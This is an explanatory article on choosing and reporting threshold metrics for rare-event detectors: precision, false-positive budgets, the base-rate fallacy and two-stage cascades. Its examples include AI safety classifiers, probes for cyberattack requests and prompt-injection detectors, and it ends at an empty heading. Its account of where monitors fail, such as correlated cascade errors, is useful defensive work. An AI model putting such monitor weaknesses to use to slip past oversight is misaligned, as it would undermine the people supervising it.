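# Choosing and reporting threshold-based metrics for detectors of rare events

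## Scores, thresholds and why rare positives change the arithmetic

A detector searches many cases for those of one kind, such as tumors among X-ray images, break-ins among computer network records, or spam among emails. Engineers describe its performance with a few rates, such as the share of tumors it finds or the share of healthy patients it wrongly picks out. These rates are easy to interpret when the two kinds of case are about equally common. When one kind is very rare, simple arithmetic means that a detector can have rates that look excellent and still be wrong about nearly everything it picks out.

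### From a score to a flag

Most detectors work in two steps. The detector first gives each case a score, a number that should be higher the more the case resembles the kind the detector is meant to find. It then flags the case if the score is above a fixed cut-off, called the threshold. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. The filter flags both emails if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first if it is 0.95.

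Many detectors in AI safety have the same build. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their detector is a probe: a small model whose input is the internal activity of a large language model (here Gemini) as it processes a prompt, and whose output is a single score between 0 and 1. If s(x) is the score of case x and τ is the threshold, the whole detector comes down to one rule:

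flag x if s(x) > τ

Training determines how a detector scores each input, but the people who run the detector can change the threshold at any time without retraining it.

A positive is a case of the kind the detector is meant to find, and any other case is a negative. Both terms describe what the case actually is, regardless of the detector's output. A false positive, or false alarm, is a negative that the detector flags.

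### The four outcomes

Suppose a chatbot service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A detector flags 80 of the harmful conversations and 0.01% of the harmless ones. Every conversation then falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful (positives) | Harmless (negatives) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Passed | 20 | 999,800 | 999,820 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

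Two of the standard rates come from the columns. Recall, also called sensitivity or the true-positive rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the detector flags, here 100 of 999,900, or 0.01%. Each rate uses only one column, so doubling the number of harmful conversations would not change either rate.

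Precision is the share of flagged cases (the top row) that are positive. Here it is 80 of 180, or 44%. Because it uses counts from both columns, it depends on how many cases each column holds. For a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation, precision is the chance that the conversation is positive.

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are positive, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. The false-positive rate in this example is coincidentally also 0.01%, so there are about as many false alarms in the day as harmful conversations. The flag rate is the share of all cases that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, here 180 in a million, or 0.018%. An operator can measure the flag rate directly on a live system, but the other rates all require somebody to find out which conversations were really harmful.

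A prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two estimates differ sevenfold because they use different units, so a prevalence is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case.

### Moving the threshold

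The 80% and the 0.01% belong to one threshold. A different threshold would give a different pair, and a threshold together with its recall and false-positive rate is an operating point. The ROC curve shows all the operating points of a detector at once, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. (The letters stand for receiver operating characteristic, and the idea comes from signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise.)

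In *ROC Analysis*, Flach (2016) builds the ROC curve from a toy test set of ten positives and ten negatives. The threshold starts above the highest score, where the detector flags nothing. Recall and false-positive rate are both zero, so the curve begins in the bottom left corner. The threshold then drops past one case at a time. Each positive it passes raises recall by a tenth and moves the curve up a step, while each negative raises the false-positive rate by a tenth and moves the curve a step to the right.

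In Flach's example the four highest scores, from 0.98 down to 0.84, all belong to positives, so the curve climbs straight up to 40% recall. The next score, 0.79, belongs to a negative, so the curve moves right. The next two scores belong to positives, so at a threshold of 0.65 the detector has 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 flags one more positive and two more negatives, which raises recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 30%. Once the threshold is below every score, the detector flags everything, and the curve ends in the top right corner with both rates at 100%.

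Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall or the false positive rate. Higher recall therefore tends to bring more false alarms, and how many more depends on how well the scores separate positives from negatives. The usual one-number summary of the ROC curve is the area under it (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative.

Since each axis is a share within one column of the outcome table, the curve looks the same whether positives make up half of all cases or one in a million. The part of the curve that matters for rare positives is also tiny. On a plot ten centimeters wide, the chatbot detector's false-positive rate of 0.01% lies a hundredth of a millimeter from the left edge.

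### Precision from Bayes' rule

Precision depends on prevalence, and we can derive the exact relation in three steps. Let N be the number of cases, π the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate.

1. There are πN positives. The detector flags a share R of them, which makes πRN true flags.
2. There are (1 − π)N negatives. The detector flags a share F of them, which makes (1 − π)FN false alarms.
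3. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags. N cancels, leaving

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a positive into the probability of a positive given a flag. With π = 0.0001, R = 0.8 and F = 0.0001, the numerator is 0.00008 and the denominator is about 0.00018, which gives the 44% in the outcome table.

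Now hold recall at 80% and prevalence at 1 in 10,000, and vary only the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | True flags a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

At this recall and prevalence, a false-positive rate of 1% gives reviewers about 125 harmless conversations for every harmful one, though the same rate would be respectable in many other applications. While false alarms far outnumber true flags, cutting the rate tenfold raises precision almost tenfold. The gain levels off once false alarms are fewer than true flags, which happens below a false-positive rate of about 0.008%.

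Recall affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. If the detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% caught all 100 harmful conversations instead of 80, its precision would rise only from 44% to 50%. The gain is limited because recall of 80% can improve by a quarter at most, while a false-positive rate can fall by several powers of ten.

Even the detectors in the poor rows of the table improve on random review. A reviewer who read conversations at random would find one harmful conversation in 10,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a reviewer who read only flagged conversations would find one in about 126. Whether that is good enough depends on how many reviewers there are and what happens to flagged users.

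The same formula shows how precision changes with prevalence when the detector's scores and threshold stay the same. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has 98.8% precision on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but only 0.8% when 1 case in 10,000 is positive. Research usually uses test sets in which positives are common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems that detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools). Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

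Abbasi and colleagues then trained their own detectors. One had a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%, which gives a precision of about 80% if half the sessions are attacks. At a prevalence of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it was 0.4%. These calculations assume that only the proportions change between test and deployment. If the harmless traffic on the live service differs in kind from the negatives in the test, the false-positive rate will change too, and a precision calculated from the test rate will be wrong.

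Dividing true flags by false alarms gives a version of Bayes' rule that is easier to do in one's head:

true flags / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × R/F

The factor π/(1 − π) depends on the traffic, and R/F depends on the operating point. For the chatbot service, these are 1/9,999 and 8,000. Their product is about 0.8, which means 80 true flags for every 100 false alarms. For half of the flags to be right at that prevalence, R/F would have to be about 10,000.

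An operating point with a larger R/F than another therefore has higher precision at every prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that check citations, makes the same point. At a base rate of 2%, only 4.0% of the entries GPT-5.1 flagged were faulty. Two DeepSeek models had a recall of at least 89%, but they flagged so many valid entries that their precision was below 3%.

The ratio also explains why 0.5 is not a natural threshold, even for a score that looks like a probability. Google warns against using 0.5 when only 0.01% of emails are spam. Suppose a filter was trained on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. A score of 0.99 then means the odds that an email is spam are 99 to 1. If only one email in 10,000 is spam, those odds must be divided by 9,999, and the chance that this email is spam is about 1%.

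### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

This problem arose in computer security in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system searches a computer network's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate limits such a system much more than its ability to recognize attacks does. He expanded on this in a 2000 journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

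The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

For his main calculation he imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that:

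- the site produces 1,000,000 log records a day;
- it suffers two attempted intrusions a day;
- each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, a figure he took from an earlier study of break-ins;
- one security officer, who probably has other duties, handles all the alarms.

Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000, a fifth of that in the chatbot example. Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to these numbers. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, 66% of alarms are real. If the system detects 70% of intrusions, which he thought more realistic, 58% of alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is at most about 2%. Axelsson concluded that a useful system needs a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 100,000 events.

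This requirement is stricter than the officer's workload alone would suggest. A rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day, and a person could look into many more than that. But Axelsson argued that an officer whose alarms are mostly false soon learns to ignore all of them, including those there would have been time to check. He mentions an old burglars' saying that the time to defeat an electronic alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. His firmer evidence came from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. This is the weakest part of the argument because, as he acknowledged, nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

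Axelsson compared his requirement with published test results, using the most favorable figure when a study gave a range. Anomaly detectors flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, and all of those tested had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close to the target, including the best signature detectors, which look for known attack patterns. He doubted that they would do as well in the field, because he suspected that the organizers of the largest test had varied the attacks between training and evaluation but kept the harmless background traffic much the same. The detectors would then have faced no new harmless activity that could trigger false alarms.

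The false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 depends on guesses. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and he admitted that treating ten records as one event sidestepped the question of how much data a system needs before it can fairly be said to have missed an attack. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would give practically the same precision, so other sites can use his reasoning but not his number. He did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would write more logs and attacks were unlikely to multiply at the same pace.

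Security researchers kept making this mistake. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists the base-rate fallacy among ten common pitfalls. Its example is a seemingly excellent detector, with 99% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. If there is one attack for every hundred harmless cases, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it finds. Arp, Quiring and colleagues also surveyed the researchers behind 30 papers from leading security conferences. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, and only 46% thought it easy to avoid.

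Companies that run AI systems face the same problem as Axelsson's security officer when they search millions of prompts for the few that ask for help with a cyberattack. Kramár and colleagues describe these prompts as very hard to tell from the everyday questions of people defending their own systems. The problem also affects detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI system will read. The benchmark *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that, at the base rates of real traffic, most of what these detectors flag is harmless.

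## Working out how many false alarms the deployment can bear

Axelsson derived his limit of one false alarm in 100,000 events from the traffic and staffing of one imagined site. Operators of other detectors can do the same calculation with their own numbers to get a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate that their deployment can bear. Evaluators often use a round figure such as 1% or 5% instead. At a million conversations a day, a 1% rate produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. That may be fine if each one costs a fraction of a cent in computing, but it is far too many if each one locks somebody out of an account.

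### What counts as one case

A detector for a chatbot might classify tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes), messages, conversations or users. The same detector has a different false-positive rate for each of these units, so the developer has to choose the unit before setting a false-alarm budget.

Suppose the detector scores every message and flags a conversation as soon as one message passes the threshold. Let f be the false-positive rate per message. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of n messages escapes with probability (1 − f)^n, so the false-positive rate per conversation is

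1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 0.1% and n = 50, this comes to 4.9%, so a per-message false alarm rate that sounds strict would flag about one in twenty harmless conversations of this length.

The errors are probably correlated. A network engineer who asks one question that resembles an attack is likely to ask several, so false flags cluster in a few conversations. At 0.1% per message, a 50-message conversation has 0.05 false flags on average. If conversations with at least one false flag have k of them on average, the detector flags a share 0.05/k of harmless conversations. That share is 1% if k is 5, and 0.1% in the extreme case where the detector flags either every message in a conversation or none (k = 50). The operator can measure the share directly by running the detector on whole harmless conversations and counting how many it flags.

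Requiring two flagged messages instead of one to flag a conversation reduces the 4.9% to 0.12% if flags are independent. The reduction is much smaller if flags cluster in the same conversations. In either case, the detector will miss harmful conversations that contain only one harmful message.

The problem is worst for detectors that work token by token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The system scores an answer while the model is still writing it, and one flag blocks the rest, so a long answer gives the system many chances to raise a false alarm. The system averages scores over neighboring tokens so that a single stray high score is not enough to trigger a flag.

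A user's chance of being falsely flagged also grows with use. With a false-positive rate of 0.01% per conversation, someone who has one harmless conversation a day has a 3.6% chance of at least one false flag in a year, again assuming independence. An operator who suspends accounts after a single flag should therefore set the budget per user per year, while one who blocks individual answers should set it per answer. The formulas below require recall and prevalence to be measured in the same unit as the budget. The running example uses conversations as the unit.

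### A budget from a precision target

An operator may start from the share of flags that should be right. Let q be that target. Setting precision equal to q in Bayes' rule and solving for the false-positive rate gives

F = R × π(1 − q) / (q(1 − π))

where R is recall and π is prevalence, as before. The factor (1 − q)/q is the number of false alarms that the operator will accept for each true flag: one at a target of 50%, nine at a target of 10%.

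In the running example, with R = 80% and π = 0.01%, a precision target of 50% gives a false-positive budget of 0.008%, or 80 false alarms a day alongside the 80 true flags. The example detector's rate of 0.01% is slightly over that budget. A target of 90% requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, while a target of 10% allows about 0.07%. The customary false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to a precision target of about 0.8%, which few operators would choose.

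The formula treats recall as fixed, but raising the threshold to cut false alarms usually lowers recall too. If reducing the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.008% lowered recall to 75%, the budget would shrink to 0.0075%, and the operator would have to raise the threshold again. It is easier to use the ROC curve, where the target is a straight line through the bottom left corner with slope q(1 − π)/((1 − q)π), here about 10,000. Every operating point on or above that line meets the target. If the curve never reaches the line, no threshold meets the target and the operator needs a better detector.

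### A budget from review capacity

Often the limit is simply how many flags people can read. If reviewers can handle K flags a day out of N conversations, true flags and false alarms together must not exceed K:

N(πR + (1 − π)F) ≤ K

and therefore

F ≤ (K/N − πR) / (1 − π)

If reviewers can check 500 flags a day and 80 of them are true, they can handle 420 false alarms, so the budget is about 0.042%. This is five times the budget for 50% precision. If the detector used all of it, 16% of flags would be right.

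You can know the prevalence much less precisely for this calculation than for a precision target. If only 10 conversations a day were harmful instead of 100, the budget would rise to 0.049%. It can never exceed 0.05%, the rate at which false alarms alone fill the queue. The calculation fails only if harmful conversations are much more common than assumed. With 1,000 a day, the detector would raise 800 true flags, and the reviewers could not keep up even if it raised no false alarms.

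Traffic affects the budget more. If the service doubled in size with the same staff and prevalence, the 160 true flags would leave room for 340 false alarms among twice as many harmless conversations, and the budget would drop to 0.017%. An operator who sets a threshold by capacity therefore has to revisit it as the service grows. The operator can do this by watching the flag rate, which can be measured without labels.

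### A budget from costs

Capacity puts a ceiling on the number of flags, but it gives no reason to use all of it, or to refuse to hire more reviewers. For that the operator has to compare the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm. Call these costs C_FN and C_FP. The expected cost per conversation is

π(1 − R)C_FN + (1 − π)F × C_FP

(The same weighted sum can serve as a metric for comparing detectors.) Lowering the threshold a little raises recall by a small amount dR and the false-positive rate by a small amount dF. This saves πC_FN × dR in misses and adds (1 − π)C_FP × dF in false alarms. It is worth doing as long as the saving is larger, so the best threshold is where the two are equal:

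dR/dF = (1 − π)C_FP / (πC_FN)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives the same condition for medical tests. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope in the running example is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. At that point on the curve, accepting 1,000 more false alarms would catch only one more harmful conversation.

To work out a false-alarm budget from a slope, the operator needs the detector's actual curve. The table below uses five invented operating points, including the one from the running example. Costs are per day, in units of the cost of one false alarm.

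| False-positive rate | Recall | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss = 100 | Cost if a miss = 1,000 | Cost if a miss = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 60% | 40 | 10 | 4,010 | 40,010 | 400,010 |
| 0.01% | 80% | 20 | 100 | 2,100 | 20,100 | 200,100 |
| 0.1% | 88% | 12 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 13,000 | 121,000 |
| 1% | 93% | 7 | 9,999 | 10,699 | 16,999 | 79,999 |
| 10% | 98% | 2 | 99,990 | 100,190 | 101,990 | 119,990 |

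If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best row is 0.1%, because the curve's average slope is 89 between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above 10, and under 6 between 0.1% and 1%. With this curve, each tenfold change in this ratio moves the best row by one. An operator who can only say that a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times worse than a false alarm therefore has a budget anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range. For rare events, Smits seems too hopeful in arguing that a rough sense of which error matters more is enough to work with, though stating a rough ratio is still better than stating none.

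With real test data, the easiest method is to compute the cost at every threshold, as in the table, and choose the threshold with the lowest cost. The slope rule is hard to apply directly because a measured ROC curve is a staircase, with a slope of either zero or infinity at any point. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* used the slope rule to choose cut-offs for a liver test, and avoided this problem by fitting a smooth curve that assumed the logarithm of liver stiffness follows a normal distribution. Such a fit is riskier for rare events because the relevant part of the curve depends on the far tail of the harmless scores, where there are few data to check the assumption.

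Default cut-offs also imply how many false alarms a miss is worth, though users may not notice. Youden's J, which some medical researchers use to pick a threshold, is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. Smits shows that maximizing J amounts to valuing a miss at (1 − π)/π false alarms, which is 9,999 in the running example. In the table, J is highest in the 1% row, which has 9,999 false alarms a day. The implied value of a miss also changes with prevalence for no good reason. Smits points out that an oncologist would hardly value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women, but using J implies different values when the disease is more common in men.

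The three methods give false-positive rates of 0.008%, 0.042% and 0.1% for the same service. If a miss is really as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the 50% precision target is hard to defend. Moving from 0.1% to 0.01% avoids 900 false alarms a day but lets through eight more harmful conversations, which are as bad as 8,000 false alarms. Review capacity is limited, but the cost table suggests that hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile.

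The best argument for a precision target is that the cost formula gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are. If reviewers start ignoring flags because most are false, as Axelsson expected of his security officer, measured recall overstates the share of harmful conversations that anyone acts on. The operator should therefore keep precision above the level at which reviewers stop paying attention. This argument does not apply where software acts on the flags, and there the cost formula is the better guide.

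### When prevalence is uncertain

Precision and cost both depend on prevalence, which operators of a new service may know only within a factor of ten or a hundred. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) recommend plotting precision against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic axis, and call the result the positive-prevalence precision (P³) curve. Drawing it requires only recall and the false-positive rate, so the test set can have any mix of positives and negatives.

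Their example is a detector with recall R = 60% and false-positive rate F = 0.1%. Its precision is 99% when one case in ten is positive, 86% at one in 100, 38% at one in 1,000 and 6% at one in 10,000. Plotted against the proportion of positives, π, on a log scale, precision follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and rises from 10% to 90% over about two powers of ten. It reaches 50% where the odds of a positive, π/(1 − π), equal F/R.

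For low prevalence, cutting the false-positive rate tenfold slides the whole curve one power of ten to the left without changing its shape. The numbers for a detector with 80% recall show this along the diagonals:

| Prevalence | Precision at F = 0.1% | Precision at F = 0.01% | Precision at F = 0.001% | Budget for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 89% | 99% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 44% | 89% | 0.008% |
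| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | 7% | 44% | 0.0008% |

If prevalence could lie anywhere in this range, the example detector's precision at a false positive rate of 0.01% could be anywhere from 7% to 89%. To be sure of 50% precision, the operator would have to plan for the lowest prevalence, limit the false positive rate to 0.0008%, and accept any resulting loss of recall. Alternatively, the operator can start with a threshold that gives reviewers a manageable number of flags at any prevalence in the range, then adjust it once they have labeled some.

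The plot is also useful when prevalence varies. Brabec and colleagues mention that a disease may be more common in one place than another. Similarly, a chatbot's business customers may send a different mix of requests from the general public. One curve covers all these cases if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. But each curve describes only one threshold, as Brabec and colleagues note, so comparing thresholds takes several curves.

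### What a flag sets off

The harm a false alarm does depends on the action it triggers. Refusing to answer harms the user more than answering slowly, and suspending their account harms them more than either. Smits makes the same distinction in medicine, where a generous cut-off suits a screening test that leads only to a doctor's visit, but a test that leads to invasive treatment needs a strict one.

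When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system passed flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, and told the user. Anthropic tuned the detectors to be cautious and reported only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A rate close to 5% would be hard to defend if the system refused flagged requests outright.

Anthropic also accepted more false alarms because undetected misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked for this reason. Users still noticed the false alarms. The newsletter Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for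 what the biology detector should catch, retrained it, and cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, this time because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

A flag that only feeds an investigation has milder consequences still. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse right after it responds. These flags do not block anything, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the stronger classifier's flags define the positives, any harm it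 did not flag does not count as a miss.

On the running example's traffic, a 1% false-positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day, twenty times what the reviewers can read. But each of Claude's assessments includes a priority score for human review. Reviewers can start at the top of the list and stop at the end of the day, so the budget for what people read can be much smaller than the budget for what the system flags.

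### Screening in two stages

Operators can also use a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and sends what it flags to a more accurate detector that needs more. Kramár and colleagues trace this design to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on finding objects in images, where a first layer that needed little compute rejected most of the negatives.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer systems by attacking them, gives the formulas for a cascade's recall and false-positive rate. If a case counts as flagged only when both stages flag it, and the stages err independently, each rate is the product of the corresponding rates for the two stages. In the running example, a first stage with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate could feed a second stage with 84% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate. Together they reach 80% recall at a false-positive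 rate of 0.01%, far below either stage's own rate. The second stage's task is also easier, because about 1 in 530 of the conversations it receives is harmful, instead of 1 in 10,000.

The weak point is the assumption that the two stages make independent errors. The harmless conversations that the first stage wrongly flags are the confusing ones, and the second stage may well flag them too. *Agentic Security* models this with a parameter for how often the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes. When it always does, the cascade is no better than its first stage. The survey therefore warns against building a cascade from two prompts to the same model. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that combining different kinds of detector helps. Their first stage is a low-compute probe that reads the model's internal activity. Its scores were less correlated with those of a separate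 classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it is stronger evidence about misses than about false alarms.

How the stages combine also matters. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compares two policies under a single false-alarm budget of 5% for the whole system. In "confirmation", the second stage checks the cases the first has flagged, and both must agree. In "screening", the second stage checks the cases the first has passed, so a flag from either stage is enough. Screening catches more, but the false alarms of the two stages add up, so they have to share the budget. The study calculates its rates from the joint decisions on each case instead of multiplying the stages' separate rates, so it doesn't have to assume that the stages are independent.

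When both stages must agree, the second stage cannot recover anything that the first has missed. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on websites, reports that a language model working alone caught 99% of one family of attacks that was absent from the training data. When a simpler first stage forwarded only the top-scoring 20% of traffic to the model, the figure fell to 79% with one kind of first stage and to 19% with another. The first stage therefore needs a loose threshold, and its false-alarm budget depends mostly on how much computation the second stage takes. If the second stage examines a share b of harmless traffic, it uses more computation in total than the first stage once each of its examinations takes more than 1/b times as much as one by the first stage. This ratio is 20 at a budget of 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

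Anthropic's system shows how far apart the two budgets can be. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month from December 1, 2025 on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment (a trial in which the detector's decisions do not affect users). The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can flag more harmless exchanges than the system can refuse because flagged exchanges go to a more accurate second stage, and the user need never notice.

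The better first stage, a probe, also saved money. An earlier version used a small language model as its first stage, which cost about a third as much to run as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a second-stage run, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A probe removes most of this expense because it reuses computation that the main model has already done.

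Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025, and Anthropic reports the difference as a drop of 87%. The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the 0.38% as an increase in refusals over the unguarded model. That increase amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the paper reports that it was not statistically significant.

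A fairer comparison comes from the production refusal rates of the earlier systems that Cunningham and colleagues built. They set the thresholds so that the detectors would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations:

| System | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (the 2025 design) | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
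| Earlier two-stage cascade | 0.1% (second stage alone) | 0.036% |

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than that of the 2025 design in this table, but two of the intermediate systems refused even less. The final system improved mainly in cost and resistance to attack. The table also shows that a threshold set on public data can give a very different rate on live traffic. Here the difference favored users, but an operator cannot count on that.

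All of these production figures are flag rates, since they count every refusal, right or wrong. To get a false-positive rate, the operator has to subtract the true flags:

F = (flag rate − πR) / (1 − π)

If Anthropic's traffic had the prevalence and recall of the running example, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean a false-positive rate of 0.042%. If nearly all the flagged queries were harmful, the false-positive rate would be close to zero. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, which is accurate only if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless. That is plausible because requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are rare, but confirming it would require labeling a sample of the refusals.

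## Metrics taken at a single threshold

Once an operator has set a limit on the false-positive rate, it is natural to compare detectors by the share of positives each one catches within that limit. This is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, often written as TPR@0.1%FPR in papers when the limit is 0.1%. It suits most detectors of rare events, but some decisions require a different metric, for instance when the operator can tolerate only a few misses or can review only 500 cases a day.

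### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Let R(τ) and F(τ) be the recall and false-positive rate at threshold τ, and let α be the highest false-positive rate allowed. Then

recall at α = max R(τ) over all thresholds τ with F(τ) ≤ α

*WaveDetect* (2026), which presents a detector of machine-written text, defines the metric this way with α = 0.1%. Statisticians call the same problem Neyman-Pearson classification. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare classes, describes it as minimizing the miss rate while keeping the false-positive rate below a chosen limit.

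On a test set with n negatives, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Work out how many false alarms the limit allows, which is αn rounded down. Call this number m.
2. Sort the negatives by score and set the threshold at the score of the (m + 1)th highest. At most m negatives then score above the threshold.
3. Count the positives that score above the threshold, and divide by the number of positives.

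With 100,000 negatives and a false positive rate limit of 0.01%, the detector can flag at most 10 negatives, so the threshold is the 11th-highest negative score. The other 99,989 negatives could have any scores below that without changing the result. The metric therefore depends on the few harmless cases that the detector scores highest.

On a ROC curve, the metric is the height of the highest point on or to the left of a vertical line at α. Flach's toy example has ten negatives, so limits of 1% and 5% both allow no false alarms, and recall is 40% at either limit. For strict limits, it helps to put the false-positive rate on a logarithmic axis, as security researchers often do according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023). On a ten-centimeter plot that runs from 0.001% to 100%, a rate of 0.01% is then visible two centimeters from the left edge.

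A detector that flags cases at random has a recall equal to its false-positive rate. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) tests whether an attacker can tell which scans were in a model's training data, and it gives 1% as the chance level for recall at a 1% false-positive rate. A recall of 5% at that false-positive rate is low, but five times the chance level.

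Some detectors return only a verdict, without a score, so they have a single operating point. The Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to classify requests are an example. If such a model has a false-positive rate of 0.2% and the limit is 0.1%, it can comply only by flagging nothing, so its recall at that limit is zero. To compare it fairly with a probe, an evaluator can set the probe's threshold to give the same 0.2% false-positive rate, then compare their recalls.

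### Why prevalence does not change it

The ROC curve does not change with prevalence, so neither does a value read off it. The running example's detector should have about 80% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01% both on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless conversations and on live traffic where 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Researchers can therefore collect as many positives as they like without matching the service's prevalence.

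This holds only if the positives and negatives are of the same kinds in both places. Medical researchers disagree about how much this matters for diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) as stable for all practical purposes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* is more cautious, citing a review in which one in three of 23 meta-analyses found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose.

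A change of 0.1 percentage points matters little for most medical tests, but it is ten times the false-positive rate in the running example, so the cautious view is safer for detectors with very strict budgets. Something other than prevalence itself may cause the change. For example, if an attacker floods a chatbot with variations on one successful trick, harmful conversations become more common, but recall changes because the detector is unusually good or bad at recognizing that trick.

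### What a single rate leaves out

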